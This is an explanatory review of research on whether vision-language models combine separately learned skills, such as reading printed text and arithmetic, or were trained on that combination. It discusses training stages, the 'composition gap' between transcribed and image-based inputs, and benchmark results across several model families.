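# Did a multimodal model combine skills or was it trained on the combination? Tracing abilities to training data

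## How multimodal models are trained, and what counts as a new combination of skills

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes text and images, and sometimes video or sound, as input. The most common kind, the vision-language model, takes images and text and answers in text. People use them to read scanned forms, explain charts and check homework. Suppose someone photographs the equation 3x + 7 = 22 and asks for x, and the model answers 5. The model may have combined reading and algebra after learning them separately, or it may have been trained on photographed equations.

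A model that combines skills and a model trained on the combination can give the same answers and get the same test score. Psychologists who study animals have long had this problem. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which borrows their methods for testing artificial agents, explains that they interpret a test result in light of the animal's previous training and its familiarity with the apparatus. They also try to rule out ways of solving the task without the ability under study. A model's previous training consists of data, so interpreting its results requires examining that data.

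The two training histories support different predictions. A model trained on photographed equations should be able to solve more of them, but its score is poor evidence that it could balance a chemical reaction from a photograph. A model that can combine reading from images with any skill it has in text should be able to balance the reaction too, and do many other tasks that nobody has tested. Some of those tasks carry risk. If a model can explain how to defeat a machine's safety cut-out from a typed description, a developer would want to know whether it can do the same from a photograph of the wiring diagram, and a test with only typed questions would not show this.

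### The parts of a model and the order of training

Most vision-language models consist of an image encoder, a connector and a language model. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes these parts in a compact model from the company Zyphra. Its image encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its connector, a small two-layer network, merges every two-by-two block of patches and converts the result into the form in which the language model represents words. Engineers call the converted pieces visual tokens, after the tokens (words or parts of words) that make up text. Each visual token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so a photograph of 1,120 by 560 pixels becomes 800 tokens. The language model receives the visual tokens and the typed question as one sequence and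 writes its answer one token at a time.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the networks, so as to raise the probability of the right answer. With v for the visual tokens, x for the question and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the answer, that probability is

P(y₁, …, yₙ | v, x) = ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | v, x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

This objective counts only text tokens and has no term for transcribing the picture. If the training answers are solutions to equations, a model can improve by reading the equation and then calculating, or by any other method of getting from pixels to solution, and the objective scores all methods the same way. Knowing the objective therefore doesn't answer the question about the photographed equation.

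Developers usually train the encoder and the language model separately and connect them afterwards, an approach called late fusion. The language model learns arithmetic, algebra and general knowledge from text. The encoder learns to recognize objects and scenes, often by matching pictures with captions. *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune, 2025) therefore classes arithmetic reasoning as a textual skill and reading printed text, or optical character recognition (OCR), as a visual one.

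Training on reading often begins at the next stage, alignment, in which developers train the connector and keep the other two parts frozen. *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes alignment data of about 150 billion tokens, all captioning and OCR. Alibaba's developers used 67 billion tokens, including OCR data, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). But a model can also be trained on combinations of skills at this stage. The connector warm-up in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), about 9.35 million samples, mixed OCR with document understanding and general questions about pictures, so the model was trained to read text and answer questions about it before developers unfroze its language model.

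In many training recipes (the stages, datasets, proportions and objectives that a developer used), the next stage is joint pretraining, in which all three parts learn together from a large mixture of data. For Qwen3-VL, the first such stage used about a trillion tokens and added web documents with pictures among the text, questions about images, and material from science and mathematics. In *What matters when building vision-language models?*, Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024) tested how much reading ability depends on this stage. They trained small trial versions of their model Idefics2 and scored them on questions about scanned documents. With images of up to 384 pixels and no OCR data, the score was 22.6. Raising the limit to 768 pixels brought it to 42.9, and adding OCR data at that resolution brought it to 49.9, so the sharper images helped nearly three times as much as the OCR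 data. Every version also had a short round of fine-tuning on document questions, so the experiment measures what OCR data adds to a model that is also trained on the final task.

In instruction fine-tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers, such as requests to count cups, summarise a chart or solve an exercise. The model learns what people will ask of it, and it probably practises together skills that it first learned separately. Reinforcement learning comes last. The model attempts a problem, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This stage can train a combination of skills without any worked solutions in the data, because it needs only a question and a checkable answer. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists mathematics, OCR and locating objects among the subjects trained this way.

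Some newer models blur these stages. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) defines early fusion as training that includes images from the first step. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) still classes most vision-language models as late-fusion, while *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a growing shift towards early fusion. The model described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot, falls between the two. Its developers took a finished text model and trained it on roughly 15 trillion further tokens, with text and images mixed at a constant ratio. More thorough mixing makes it harder to identify a point in training when a model could do algebra but had not yet been trained on images of pages.

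### Skills, tasks and unseen combinations

Ontalvilla and colleagues define a skill as an ability a model acquires through training, and a task as a set of instructions with correct answers, used to measure skills. One task may require several skills, which is why a model can sometimes solve a task it was not trained on. Following earlier work on language models, they define skill composition as combining learned skills in ways that did not occur in training.

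Yao, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Error-driven Data-efficient Large Multimodal Model Tuning*, adopt a testable definition of a skill. Each skill has a set of examples, and training a model on some of them improves its performance on the rest. Reading print is a skill by this definition because practice on some pages helps with others, whereas a memorised answer is not, because it helps with nothing else. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) similarly limits the term to reusable procedures, such as arithmetic operations, and excludes knowledge of facts.

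An unseen combination of skills can be defined exactly using sets. Let T be all the data from every stage of training, A the set of examples that require reading print, and B the set of examples that require algebra. The combination is unseen if T contains members of A and members of B but no example that belongs to both. In that case, success on a task that needs both skills is skill composition.

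There must be many unseen combinations, because a list of 1,000 skills yields 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples, and no collection of training data is likely to cover them all. Showing that one particular pair is missing is much harder, partly because somebody has to decide what each skill includes. Suppose a model has answered thousands of questions about photographed letters, such as who signed them or when they were dated, but has never had to calculate with anything it read. A question that requires adding up figures in a letter is new to this model if it is classed as "reading plus arithmetic", but not if it is classed as "answering questions about an image of text".

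In *STaD*, An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with text-only problems. They had a language model split school mathematics problems into steps and label each step with a skill, using vocabularies of 5, 10, 20 and 40 labels. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day; she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model labeled the steps as follows.

| Labels in the vocabulary | Find the day's total | Take away three eggs, then four | Count the eggs left | Multiply by the price |
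|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Quantitative language comprehension | Sequential quantity tracking | Sequential quantity tracking | Unit conversion and rate reasoning |
| 10 | Narrative-to-math translation | Sequential quantity tracking | Sequential quantity tracking | Rate and proportional reasoning |
| 20 | Word-problem interpretation | Basic arithmetic operations | Sequential quantity tracking | Monetary cost and change calculation |
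| 40 | Extracting quantitative data from text | Sequential quantity tracking | Determining remaining quantity | Using unit rates to compute totals |

If the egg problem were a picture, a researcher searching the training images for the skill in the last column might count any photographed till receipt with change given as a match under the 20-label vocabulary, but might not under the 40-label one. The labels also don't nest, since subtraction moves to "basic arithmetic" at 20 labels and moves back at 40. An and colleagues chose 40 labels for these problems and 20 for two other benchmarks, based on how evenly the labels spread, how few steps ended up under "other" and how much the labels overlapped. Those criteria are reasonable for finding a model's weak spots, which was the purpose of the work, but none of them concerns how a model learned its skills.

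When narrower labels sit inside broader ones, narrowing A and B can only shrink their overlap in the training data, so finer labels make more combinations look new. At the extreme, every test item is its own combination and every correct answer counts as composition, whereas under the single label "answering questions about pictures", no answer does. Very narrow labels also change the kind of failure one finds. Yao and colleagues count "identify the poles of a magnet" as a skill, and a model without it gets a magnet question wrong because it lacks that skill, however well it combines others. A claim of novelty therefore means little until the people making it have said which labels they are using, preferably before looking at the data.

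### Four explanations of a correct answer

A model could have arrived at the answer x = 5 in any of four ways. Its training data may have included the test item itself, the same type of task, or a closely related task, or the model may have combined separate skills for the first time.

If the photograph shows a textbook page, and a scan of that page with its solution was in the training data, the model may have recalled the answer. The presence of test items or near copies in training data is called contamination, and success on contaminated items doesn't predict success on others. Contamination is detected by matching training data against test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes such a search on text, comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by identical stretches of wording, retrieval of near duplicates and similarity of meaning.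 Checking for identical wording alone is not enough. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier studies that string matching misses paraphrased items, and that items also leak in through datasets derived from a benchmark. Matching is harder with pictures, because a photograph and a typed copy have no string in common until someone transcribes the photograph. The language model may also have been trained on the equation as plain text long before it had an encoder. In that case it would be reading the equation from the photograph and recalling the answer, without doing any algebra.

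Training on the same type of task is the most likely explanation for such abilities in many current models. Qwen3-VL's developers collected more than 60 million school and undergraduate exercises as reasoning data, and synthesised over 12 million further reasoning samples paired with images. A new photographed exercise is therefore similar to what the model was trained on, and a good score predicts good scores on similar exercises. Training examples with the same kind of input and the same task would support this explanation, even if the numbers differ. Report summaries often lack this detail. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* does not separate exercises whose question appears in the image from those with a typed question beside a diagram, which is the distinction that matters for a photographed equation. For a later fine-tuning set, the developers removed mathematics problems that a text model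 could solve without the image, but both kinds of exercise can pass this filter.

A close relative is a different task that shares most of the work. For example, Qwen3-VL also learned to transcribe pictures of typeset equations into LaTeX, a markup language for mathematical formulas. If its training had contained those transcriptions but no exercises in pictures, it would have practised everything the photographed equation requires except solving it. Success would then predict success on similar tasks, with less confidence the more they differ. A search of the data can show that relatives are present and the task itself is absent, but measuring how much the relatives contributed requires removing them, training again and seeing how far accuracy drops. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents learn from practice on business tasks, illustrates the danger of overlooking relatives. Where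 practice tasks demonstrate the procedure that the test requires, improvement may be the reuse of a template. If skills are labelled broadly, transcribing equations is the reading half of the job rather than a close relative, and the case belongs with first-time joining.

Moonshot's model may have combined skills in a new way. At the start of fine-tuning, its developers used only text, in which image operations were written as short programs. Afterwards the model could apply such programs to real pictures, for example to count objects or estimate their size. The fine-tuning data did not contain this combination. It is much less clear whether the combination was new to training as a whole, because joint pretraining had included OCR, locating objects and screenshots, and the developers think this earlier mixing made the transfer possible. They also found that the model at this point sometimes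 ignored the picture. They then applied reinforcement learning to counting, charts and science problems that require an image. Counting could therefore be a new combination of skills in the model midway through training, but in the released model it can be explained by direct training on counting.

To show that a model combined two skills for the first time, researchers must show that its training data included each skill but never the combination, at any stage, including the data used to train the encoder and the language model. A search that finds no example of the combination makes the claim more plausible but doesn't prove it, since a single missed example would refute it. For simple pairs, such as two objects in one picture, researchers can count how often both occur together. Outsiders cannot search the training data of most models. Ontalvilla and colleagues exclude closed models from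 their study because outsiders cannot tell which skills the developers trained. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, only partly solve this problem because many are trained on synthetic data from closed models, as Shapourian and colleagues point out.

Another way is to design the tasks so that the combination is missing from practice. In each of 24 groups of tasks, *GDPevo* spreads individual rules over five practice tasks and recombines them in five test tasks. This controls what the agent practises, but not what was in its underlying model's pretraining data. Even a model with both skills may combine them badly. Ontalvilla and colleagues measured this shortfall, the composition gap, by turning written exam questions into pictures.

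## Exam questions shown as images: a test of reading plus reasoning

Ontalvilla and colleagues turned the written exam questions in five standard sets into images, which changes how a model receives each question but not its content. They used these images to measure how well seven open-weight models combine reading with reasoning, then searched the models' training data for reasons why some did this better than others.

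### One problem asked in three ways

One of the questions is the egg problem described above, which comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The right answer is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day.

In direct inference, the model is called once, with a picture of the problem and a typed request to solve it, explain its reasoning and end with the answer. The request includes no instruction about reading. LLaVA 1.6-Mistral-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, answered $6.50. Its explanation described a farmer who sells three types of egg by the dozen and muffins at $1.50 each. The eggs, the muffins and the $2 are in the picture, but the model made up the rest.

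Cascaded inference splits the work into two calls to the same model. In the first, the model receives the picture and returns only a transcription. In the second, the researchers' program sends only the transcription and asks the model to solve the problem. The model no longer has to work out that it should read before it calculates, but if it misreads a number, it can't recheck the picture.

Oracle inference skips the reading altogether. The model receives the original text of the problem, with the same request to solve it that cascaded inference uses. The three accuracies separate two sources of error:

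oracle − direct = (oracle − cascaded) + (cascaded − direct).

Llama 3.2 11B, from Meta, solved 84.23% of the GSM8K problems under oracle inference, 81.05% under cascaded inference and 63.59% under direct inference. The drop of 3.18 percentage points from oracle to cascaded was due to faulty transcription. Accuracy fell another 17.46 points from cascaded to direct, a difference called the composition gap, because the model combined its reading and arithmetic less well than the researchers' program did.

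A large gap is good evidence that a model has both skills and combines them badly. A small gap is harder to interpret. The model may combine the skills well, or it may have been trained on questions in pictures, in which case direct inference requires no new combination. It may also lack one of the skills. LLaVA 1.6-Vicuna-13B solved only 4.60% of the competition mathematics problems in MATH when given the exact text, so its score could not fall much when the problems were shown as pictures.

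### The gap in seven models

The five sets were GSM8K, MATH (500 problems, with formulas typeset before rendering), the easy and challenge parts of ARC (school science questions), and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects). The researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning in every mode. These are the average accuracies over the five sets, in per cent, with differences in percentage points.

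| Model | Oracle | Cascaded | Direct | Cost of misreading | Composition gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6-Vicuna-13B | 47.86 | 41.12 | 18.93 | 6.74 | 22.19 |
| LLaVA 1.6-Mistral-7B | 54.31 | 45.67 | 29.12 | 8.64 | 16.55 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 76.98 | 74.46 | 55.40 | 2.52 | 19.06 |
| Molmo-7B | 66.25 | 61.83 | 53.07 | 4.42 | 8.76 |
| Molmo-72B | 86.20 | 80.88 | 75.44 | 5.32 | 5.44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.42 | 80.10 | 77.65 | 1.32 | 2.45 |
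| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 91.48 | 89.84 | 89.45 | 1.64 | 0.39 |

Every average gap is positive, although Ontalvilla and colleagues do not regard Qwen2.5-VL-72B's gap of 0.39 points as meaningful. Surprisingly, Llama's largest gaps were on ARC, where questions need little calculation, so long arithmetic was not the main obstacle. On the easy part of ARC, Llama scored 94.74% under cascaded inference and 69.23% under direct inference, even though it made only about one word error per hundred words when transcribing these questions.

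Llama's gap on MATH was only 4.00 points, but misreading lowered its score by a further 5.80 points, so cascaded inference underestimates what a good combination of its skills could achieve. Its transcriptions of these problems averaged more than five word errors for every word of the original, which is possible because inserted words count as errors. Since accuracy fell so little, most of the errors probably come from a few transcriptions that ran on far too long.

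All five sets are public and older than the models, so recalling answers seen in text may have raised the models' oracle and cascaded scores. If the models recall answers less reliably when the question is an image, part of the gap arises because they fail to recognise a familiar question, which has little to do with reasoning.

### Whether training data explains the small gaps

Ontalvilla and colleagues think the Molmo and Qwen2.5-VL models had trained on the combination. They found mathematics problems presented in pictures in PixMo-AskModelAnything, a set of questions and answers about images used to train Molmo. For Qwen2.5-VL, they relied on the developers' report, which they read as describing training on invoices, forms, receipts, tables and diagrams. On this account, the combination would have been new only to LLaVA and Llama, which have gaps of 16 to 22 points.

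The evidence is better for Molmo than for Qwen2.5-VL. A mathematics problem in a picture requires both reading and reasoning, the combination being tested, whereas a question about a receipt may require only finding a number and copying it. Even for Molmo, finding examples by hand shows only that they exist, not how many there are or how much they contributed.

The comparison also covers only four model families, so anything else that separates Molmo and Qwen2.5-VL from LLaVA and Llama would fit the results equally well. Neither stronger reasoning nor better transcription is enough for a small gap, though. Llama's oracle average is more than 10 points above Molmo-7B's, and it makes 7 word errors per hundred words on MMLU compared with Molmo-7B's 34, but its gap is over twice as large.

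Within a family, larger models seem to have smaller gaps. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters reduces the gap from 8.76 to 5.44 points in Molmo and from 2.45 to 0.39 in Qwen2.5-VL. Size can't explain the differences between families, because Llama and the larger LLaVA have more parameters than the small Molmo and Qwen models but much larger gaps.

Image resolution is harder to rule out. Laurençon and colleagues found that sharper images helped a lot with scanned documents, and the seven models process images differently. But low resolution should also hurt transcription, and Llama transcribed ARC almost perfectly, so it could make out the words. Resolution could explain Llama's gap only if slight blur does more harm when the model has to read and solve a question together than when it only transcribes it. Testing that would require varying the resolution for a single model, but Ontalvilla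 and colleagues compared finished models that differ in many ways.

The evidence that fits their explanation least well comes from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the report they cite for Llama 3.2, gives examples of synthetic training data that include "rendering texts from question-answer datasets as images". This nearly describes the test, yet Llama 3.2 has the second-largest gap of the seven models. The passage covers methods that the developers explored and gives no quantities, so Llama may have been trained on very few such images, or mostly on questions with short answers. But if this passage does not predict a small gap for Llama, a mention of receipts and forms can hardly explain Qwen2.5-VL's small gap. To support the explanation, we would need to know the amount and kind of training data, which neither report passage gives.

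### Card games as a less familiar task

Ontalvilla and colleagues also tested the idea with two card games, which developers are less likely to have trained models on. In Sort, a picture shows four playing cards in ascending order, and the model must say where a fifth card, named in the typed request, belongs. In Sum, the model adds up four cards under invented rules: spades get five extra points, clubs with even numbers lose two, and red cards count double. For example, the two of clubs, seven of spades, five of hearts and ace of diamonds make 0 + 12 + 10 + 2 = 24. Each game has 1,000 randomly generated items, so models cannot have memorised the answers from an old benchmark.

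The researchers report a pronounced gap for Molmo-7B, Molmo-72B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and suggest that the games' novelty may explain it. Subtracting the direct scores in their tables from the cascaded scores gives a more mixed result, shown here in percentage points.

| Model | Exam questions | Sort | Sum | Average of Sort and Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6-Vicuna-13B | 22.19 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
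| LLaVA 1.6-Mistral-7B | 16.55 | 8.90 | −0.50 | 4.20 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 19.06 | 13.00 | 32.90 | 22.95 |
| Molmo-7B | 8.76 | 2.50 | 13.50 | 8.00 |
| Molmo-72B | 5.44 | 4.80 | 7.10 | 5.95 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.45 | 16.80 | 1.00 | 8.90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.39 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Only Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a clearly larger average gap on the cards than on the exam questions. The Molmo averages are nearly the same on both. If practice on pictured mathematics problems had kept Molmo's exam gap small, we would expect a larger gap on the cards. Qwen2.5-VL-72B has almost no gap on either. It may be able to combine skills it never practised together, or its developers may have trained it on something like these games.

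The increase for Qwen2.5-VL-7B comes entirely from Sort. The model identified every card correctly in both games. In Sort, it placed the new card correctly 75.00% of the time when given the cards as text, but only 57.60% of the time when given the picture. No other result in the study shows a clearer failure to combine skills. In Sum, its accuracy was close to 52% in all three modes, so the arithmetic limited its accuracy and the picture made no difference. Sum has the stranger rules, so if novelty caused the gap, we would expect to see it in Sum.

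Molmo-7B has the opposite pattern, although its Sort figure is uncertain. Its gap on Sort is 2.5 points here but 7.0 in a comparison of prompts in the study's appendix. The low figures for LLaVA 1.6-Vicuna-13B mean very little, because the model scored 22.90% even when it had the cards as text, and guessing among the five possible positions for the new card would give about 20%.

The games also change the visual skill from reading print to recognising ranks and suits. That change alone could widen or narrow a model's gap, even if the combination were equally familiar.

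### Asking for the steps, and training on them

If a model has both skills, telling it to use them in order might be enough. Ontalvilla and colleagues tried a composition-specific prompt, which asks the model in one call to extract the text from the picture and then solve the problem. On the egg problem, LLaVA 1.6-Mistral-7B copied the question correctly, worked out that nine eggs were left and gave the correct answer of $18.

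The researchers examined 50 other GSM8K problems that this model solved only with the special prompt. Under direct inference, it had tried to solve each problem straight from the image, getting some details wrong and reasoning more simply. When scores are averaged over the five exam sets, the prompt closed 84% of this model's gap and 71% of LLaVA 1.6-Vicuna-13B's. It closed 49% for Molmo-72B, 11% for Molmo-7B and 3% for Llama, and it made Qwen2.5-VL-7B very slightly worse. LLaVA's developers had evidently given it two skills that it could combine but seldom did without the prompt. Llama's difficulty must be different, since the same prompt barely helped it.

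Scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. Molmo-7B scored between 26.5% and 51.3% on Sort across five versions of the prompt, compared with 42.4% for direct inference. A single failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot combine two skills.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 on the combination. They had it solve the text version of each training problem, kept all its solutions, right or wrong, and trained it to give the same solutions when shown the problem as an image. They trained a separate model on each training set and tested every model on all the tasks. The table gives accuracy under direct inference, except in the second row.

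| Fine-tuned on | GSM8K | ARC easy | ARC challenge | MMLU | MATH | Sort | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.59 | 69.23 | 61.43 | 46.37 | 36.40 | 44.60 | 11.30 |
| Nothing (cascaded) | 81.05 | 94.74 | 87.88 | 68.21 | 40.40 | 57.60 | 44.20 |
| GSM8K | 66.87 | 71.04 | 63.40 | 47.48 | 32.80 | 46.70 | 11.60 |
| ARC | 66.94 | 79.88 | 65.10 | 50.08 | 34.80 | 45.70 | 9.70 |
| MATH | 64.97 | 73.48 | 60.58 | 46.27 | 38.80 | 47.20 | 8.90 |
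| Counting objects | 57.84 | 64.94 | 58.19 | 43.73 | 33.00 | 49.70 | 1.30 |
| Sort | 68.23 | 69.53 | 61.60 | 46.47 | 38.00 | 63.30 | 14.40 |
| Sum | 66.18 | 71.51 | 62.20 | 47.12 | 34.60 | 60.60 | 71.90 |

Training on pictures of GSM8K problems raised accuracy on GSM8K by only 3.28 points, less than a fifth of the gap. Training on Sort raised it by 4.64 points, so the skill that improved was not specific to pictured mathematics problems. Accuracy rose far more on the cards, going from 11.30% to 71.90% on Sum, which is higher than the 62.10% the original model achieved from text. That training must have improved more than the model's ability to combine two skills, and it probably taught the model the game.

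Transfer was uneven. Training on GSM8K lowered accuracy on MATH by 3.60 points, and training on counting lowered accuracy on all five exam sets and on Sum. Ontalvilla and colleagues conclude that the gap closes fully only when a model is trained and tested on the same dataset. In their own results, however, the model trained on Sum closed the gap on Sort, scoring 60.60%, above the original model's cascaded score of 57.60%.

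Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) later got much larger effects from a similar method in *Reading, Not Thinking*. They trained models to reproduce, from pictures of problems, the solutions the models had written when given the problems as text, mostly keeping only solutions with correct answers. Training on GSM8K raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on pictures of GSM8K problems from 30.71% to 92.72%, level with its accuracy on text. Training the same model on pictures of MMLU questions instead still reduced the gap between text and pictures on GSM8K from 62.85 points to 8.57. Since training on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge closed most of the gap, a lack of practice on arithmetic in pictures can't have been its main cause.

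Sun and colleagues attribute the problem to short answers. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 618 characters per answer when it received text but only 32 when it received a picture, too few to show its working. Training on full solutions made the model show its working again. The Spanish team had asked its Llama model for step-by-step reasoning from the start, so that model probably had less to gain from such training. The two studies also used different models and training settings, and either difference could explain some of the contrast.

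A third experiment comes closest to testing whether training on the combination makes the gap small. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, picked mathematics problems that a model could solve as text but not as a picture. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on the pictures and another on the same problems as text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is also in the Ontalvilla study, scored 58.3% on pictures of MATH problems before training, 64.8% after practising on pictures and 58.5% after practising on text. Both copies practised on the same problems, so the difference between them came from the pictures. For Qwen3-VL-8B, text practice alone raised the score from 70.9% to 79.3%, and picture practice raised it to 82.4%, so most of its improvement did not depend on pictures.

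These experiments show that training on rendered questions can narrow the gap, but not that Molmo or Qwen2.5-VL got their small gaps that way. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 6.5 points from a modest amount of extra training, which suggests that its original training had left much to learn.

### Text against images in 2026

Lau and colleagues also measured the composition gap, under other names, on the 500 MATH problems that Ontalvilla and colleagues had used. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.80% with its own transcriptions and 58.27% with pictures, a gap of 6.53 points. In the earlier study it had scored 61.80% in both modes, so there was no gap. With 500 problems, chance alone can move a score by two or three points. The earlier team also made the model convert typeset formulas back into code, which it did with about 37 word errors per hundred words, and this may have lowered its score with transcriptions.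 Such choices can evidently create or remove a gap of a few points on one benchmark.

Lau and colleagues report that 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers from pictures were on problems it had transcribed correctly. This figure isn't decisive, because the model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly and would have gotten many of the same problems wrong from text too. Its accuracy when given its own transcriptions is much better evidence. That accuracy was 76.40%, about the same as the 75.53% from the original text and higher than the 70.87% from pictures.

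Their measurements also show that short answers don't explain the whole gap between text and pictures. When asked to reason step by step, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote answers of about the same length for text (949 tokens) and pictures (985 tokens), but a gap of 5.5 points remained. Short answers may still explain the 60-point differences that Sun and colleagues found.

Some of those very large differences are probably artefacts. In the study by Sun and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 19.48% of the GSM8K problems from plain text, but it solved 85.14% under oracle inference in the Ontalvilla study. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.92% when the picture contained both the problem and the instruction, and 4.47% when the instruction was typed beside the picture. Typing the instruction does not remove a model's ability to do arithmetic, so the prompt, or the way the researchers extracted answers, must have determined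 many of these scores.

Most comparisons on newer models report only text and image accuracy. The difference between them includes misreading, so it is not the composition gap in the strict sense. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared over 30 models on 1,500 questions, each presented both as typed text and as text rendered as an image. Of these questions, 500 consisted of text alone and the rest came with a separate picture. The table combines some of these results with results from Lau and colleagues, who added GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

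| Model | Questions | Text | Image | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | MATH | 95.9 | 93.8 | −2.1 | Lau and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPQA Diamond | 82.0 | 77.8 | −4.2 | Lau and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 31B | MATH | 96.7 | 94.0 | −2.7 | Lau and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 31B | GPQA Diamond | 76.1 | 66.0 | −10.1 | Lau and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-27B | MATH | 97.0 | 94.2 | −2.8 | Lau and colleagues |
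| Qwen3.6-27B | GPQA Diamond | 73.9 | 65.6 | −8.3 | Lau and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | VISTA-Bench | 81.9 | 80.3 | −1.6 | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-122B | VISTA-Bench | 79.6 | 75.5 | −4.1 | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | VISTA-Bench | 69.5 | 57.8 | −11.7 | Liu and colleagues |

On school and competition mathematics, the best models now lose only two or three points when the question is shown as an image. They lose more on harder science questions, where scores also have more room to fall. Individual figures still depend heavily on the study, so one result alone can give a wrong idea of a model. On the 500 text-only questions in *VISTA-Bench*, which come from MMLU, GPT-5.2 fell from 83.2% to 70.2%. Sun and colleagues also tested it on MMLU and found a fall from 92.33% to 90.93%.

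Newer models with more training data do not always do better, either. Qwen3-VL's developers collected tens of millions of exercises, as described above, but Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scored 15.9 points lower on *VISTA-Bench* when the questions were rendered as images instead of given as text. The older and smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped by 2.7 points. Its text score was much lower, which left less room for a drop, but it still scored higher on the rendered questions, with 51.7% against 50.8%. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this counts against the training-data explanation without knowing how many of the exercises had their question inside the image.

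Liu and colleagues suspect that weak reading causes much of the loss. They ran the rendered questions through an OCR program and gave the models the resulting text. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 52.3% to 56.0%, about halfway to its 59.1% on typed questions. The improvement doesn't show that weak reading was the cause, because with OCR text the model no longer has to read the image or combine reading with reasoning. Cascaded inference, in which the model answers from its own transcription, would have separated poor reading from difficulty combining the two skills.

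The appearance of the text also matters. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font could shift accuracy by up to 47 points, with handwriting lowering it the most. Images of real pages sometimes produced higher accuracy than plain text. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 51.92% with the extracted text and 77.25% with images of the original pages. Sun and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models on many such pages, which would make a dense PDF more familiar to a model than a clean black-on-white rendering of a single question. If so, the accuracy gap between questions given as text and the same questions rendered as images partly reflects an unfamiliar format, even if the model was trained on reading and reasoning together.

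Two other studies used pictures that contain more than text. *ChemArgus* (2026) compares chemistry problems that include figures with versions that replace each figure with a written description. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 scored 6.5 to 7.7 points lower with the figures, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 2.0 points higher. *ChemArgus* supplies the descriptions, so the comparison resembles oracle against direct inference, and a lower score may simply mean that a model misread a figure.

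In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced words in MMLU questions with pictures of the things they name, so a question about playing cards might show an ace instead of the word. Across 42 models, accuracy fell by an average of 19.6 points. Models trained for extended reasoning lost 10.1 points and the others lost 25.5. The loss was much smaller when the researchers inserted pictures of the printed words instead. That would fit the training-data explanation, since developers train models heavily on printed text and probably rarely on sentences with photographs in place of nouns. Ambiguous pictures are a simpler explanation for at least some of the loss. Two people who checked a sample chose the intended meaning from four options about nine times in ten, and the average question contained between four and five pictures.

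## Counting objects: when a model does better without combining the parts

Ontalvilla and colleagues also tested counting, which they split into finding every object of a given kind (a visual skill) and counting the entries in the list (a textual one). Molmo-7B did far better without the split. It averaged 58.58% on two sets of questions under direct inference, but 24.60% under cascaded inference, when it had to list the objects in one call and count the list in another. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better with two calls, averaging 70.50% compared with 65.92% under direct inference.

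The CV-Bench test set has multiple-choice questions, such as how many bottles are in a picture. It doesn't record where the objects are, so the researchers built a second set, COCO-Count, from 4,952 photographs in COCO, a public collection with a box marked around each object. For each photograph, they picked one kind of object at random. They used the boxes to test each step separately, checking the objects a model found and asking it to count the objects in a correct list given as text.

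### What the two steps can explain

Suppose the steps are independent and a wrong list never leads to the right total. Then

P(right total) = P(right list) × P(right count from a right list).

For Molmo-7B this gives 0.468 × 0.381 = 17.8%, and the measured cascaded accuracy was 16.07%. For Molmo-72B it gives 0.659 × 0.797 = 52.5%, and the measured accuracy was 53.29%. The table shows the same calculation for all seven models on COCO-Count, as percentages.

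| Model | Finding objects | Counting a correct list | Product | Cascaded | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 46.82 | 38.11 | 17.84 | 16.07 | 56.62 |
| Molmo-72B | 65.87 | 79.68 | 52.49 | 53.29 | 57.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.65 | 99.53 | 67.33 | 70.31 | 66.36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 70.76 | 99.91 | 70.70 | 70.44 | 65.17 |
| LLaVA 1.6-Vicuna-13B | 65.18 | 90.89 | 59.24 | 63.22 | 52.97 |
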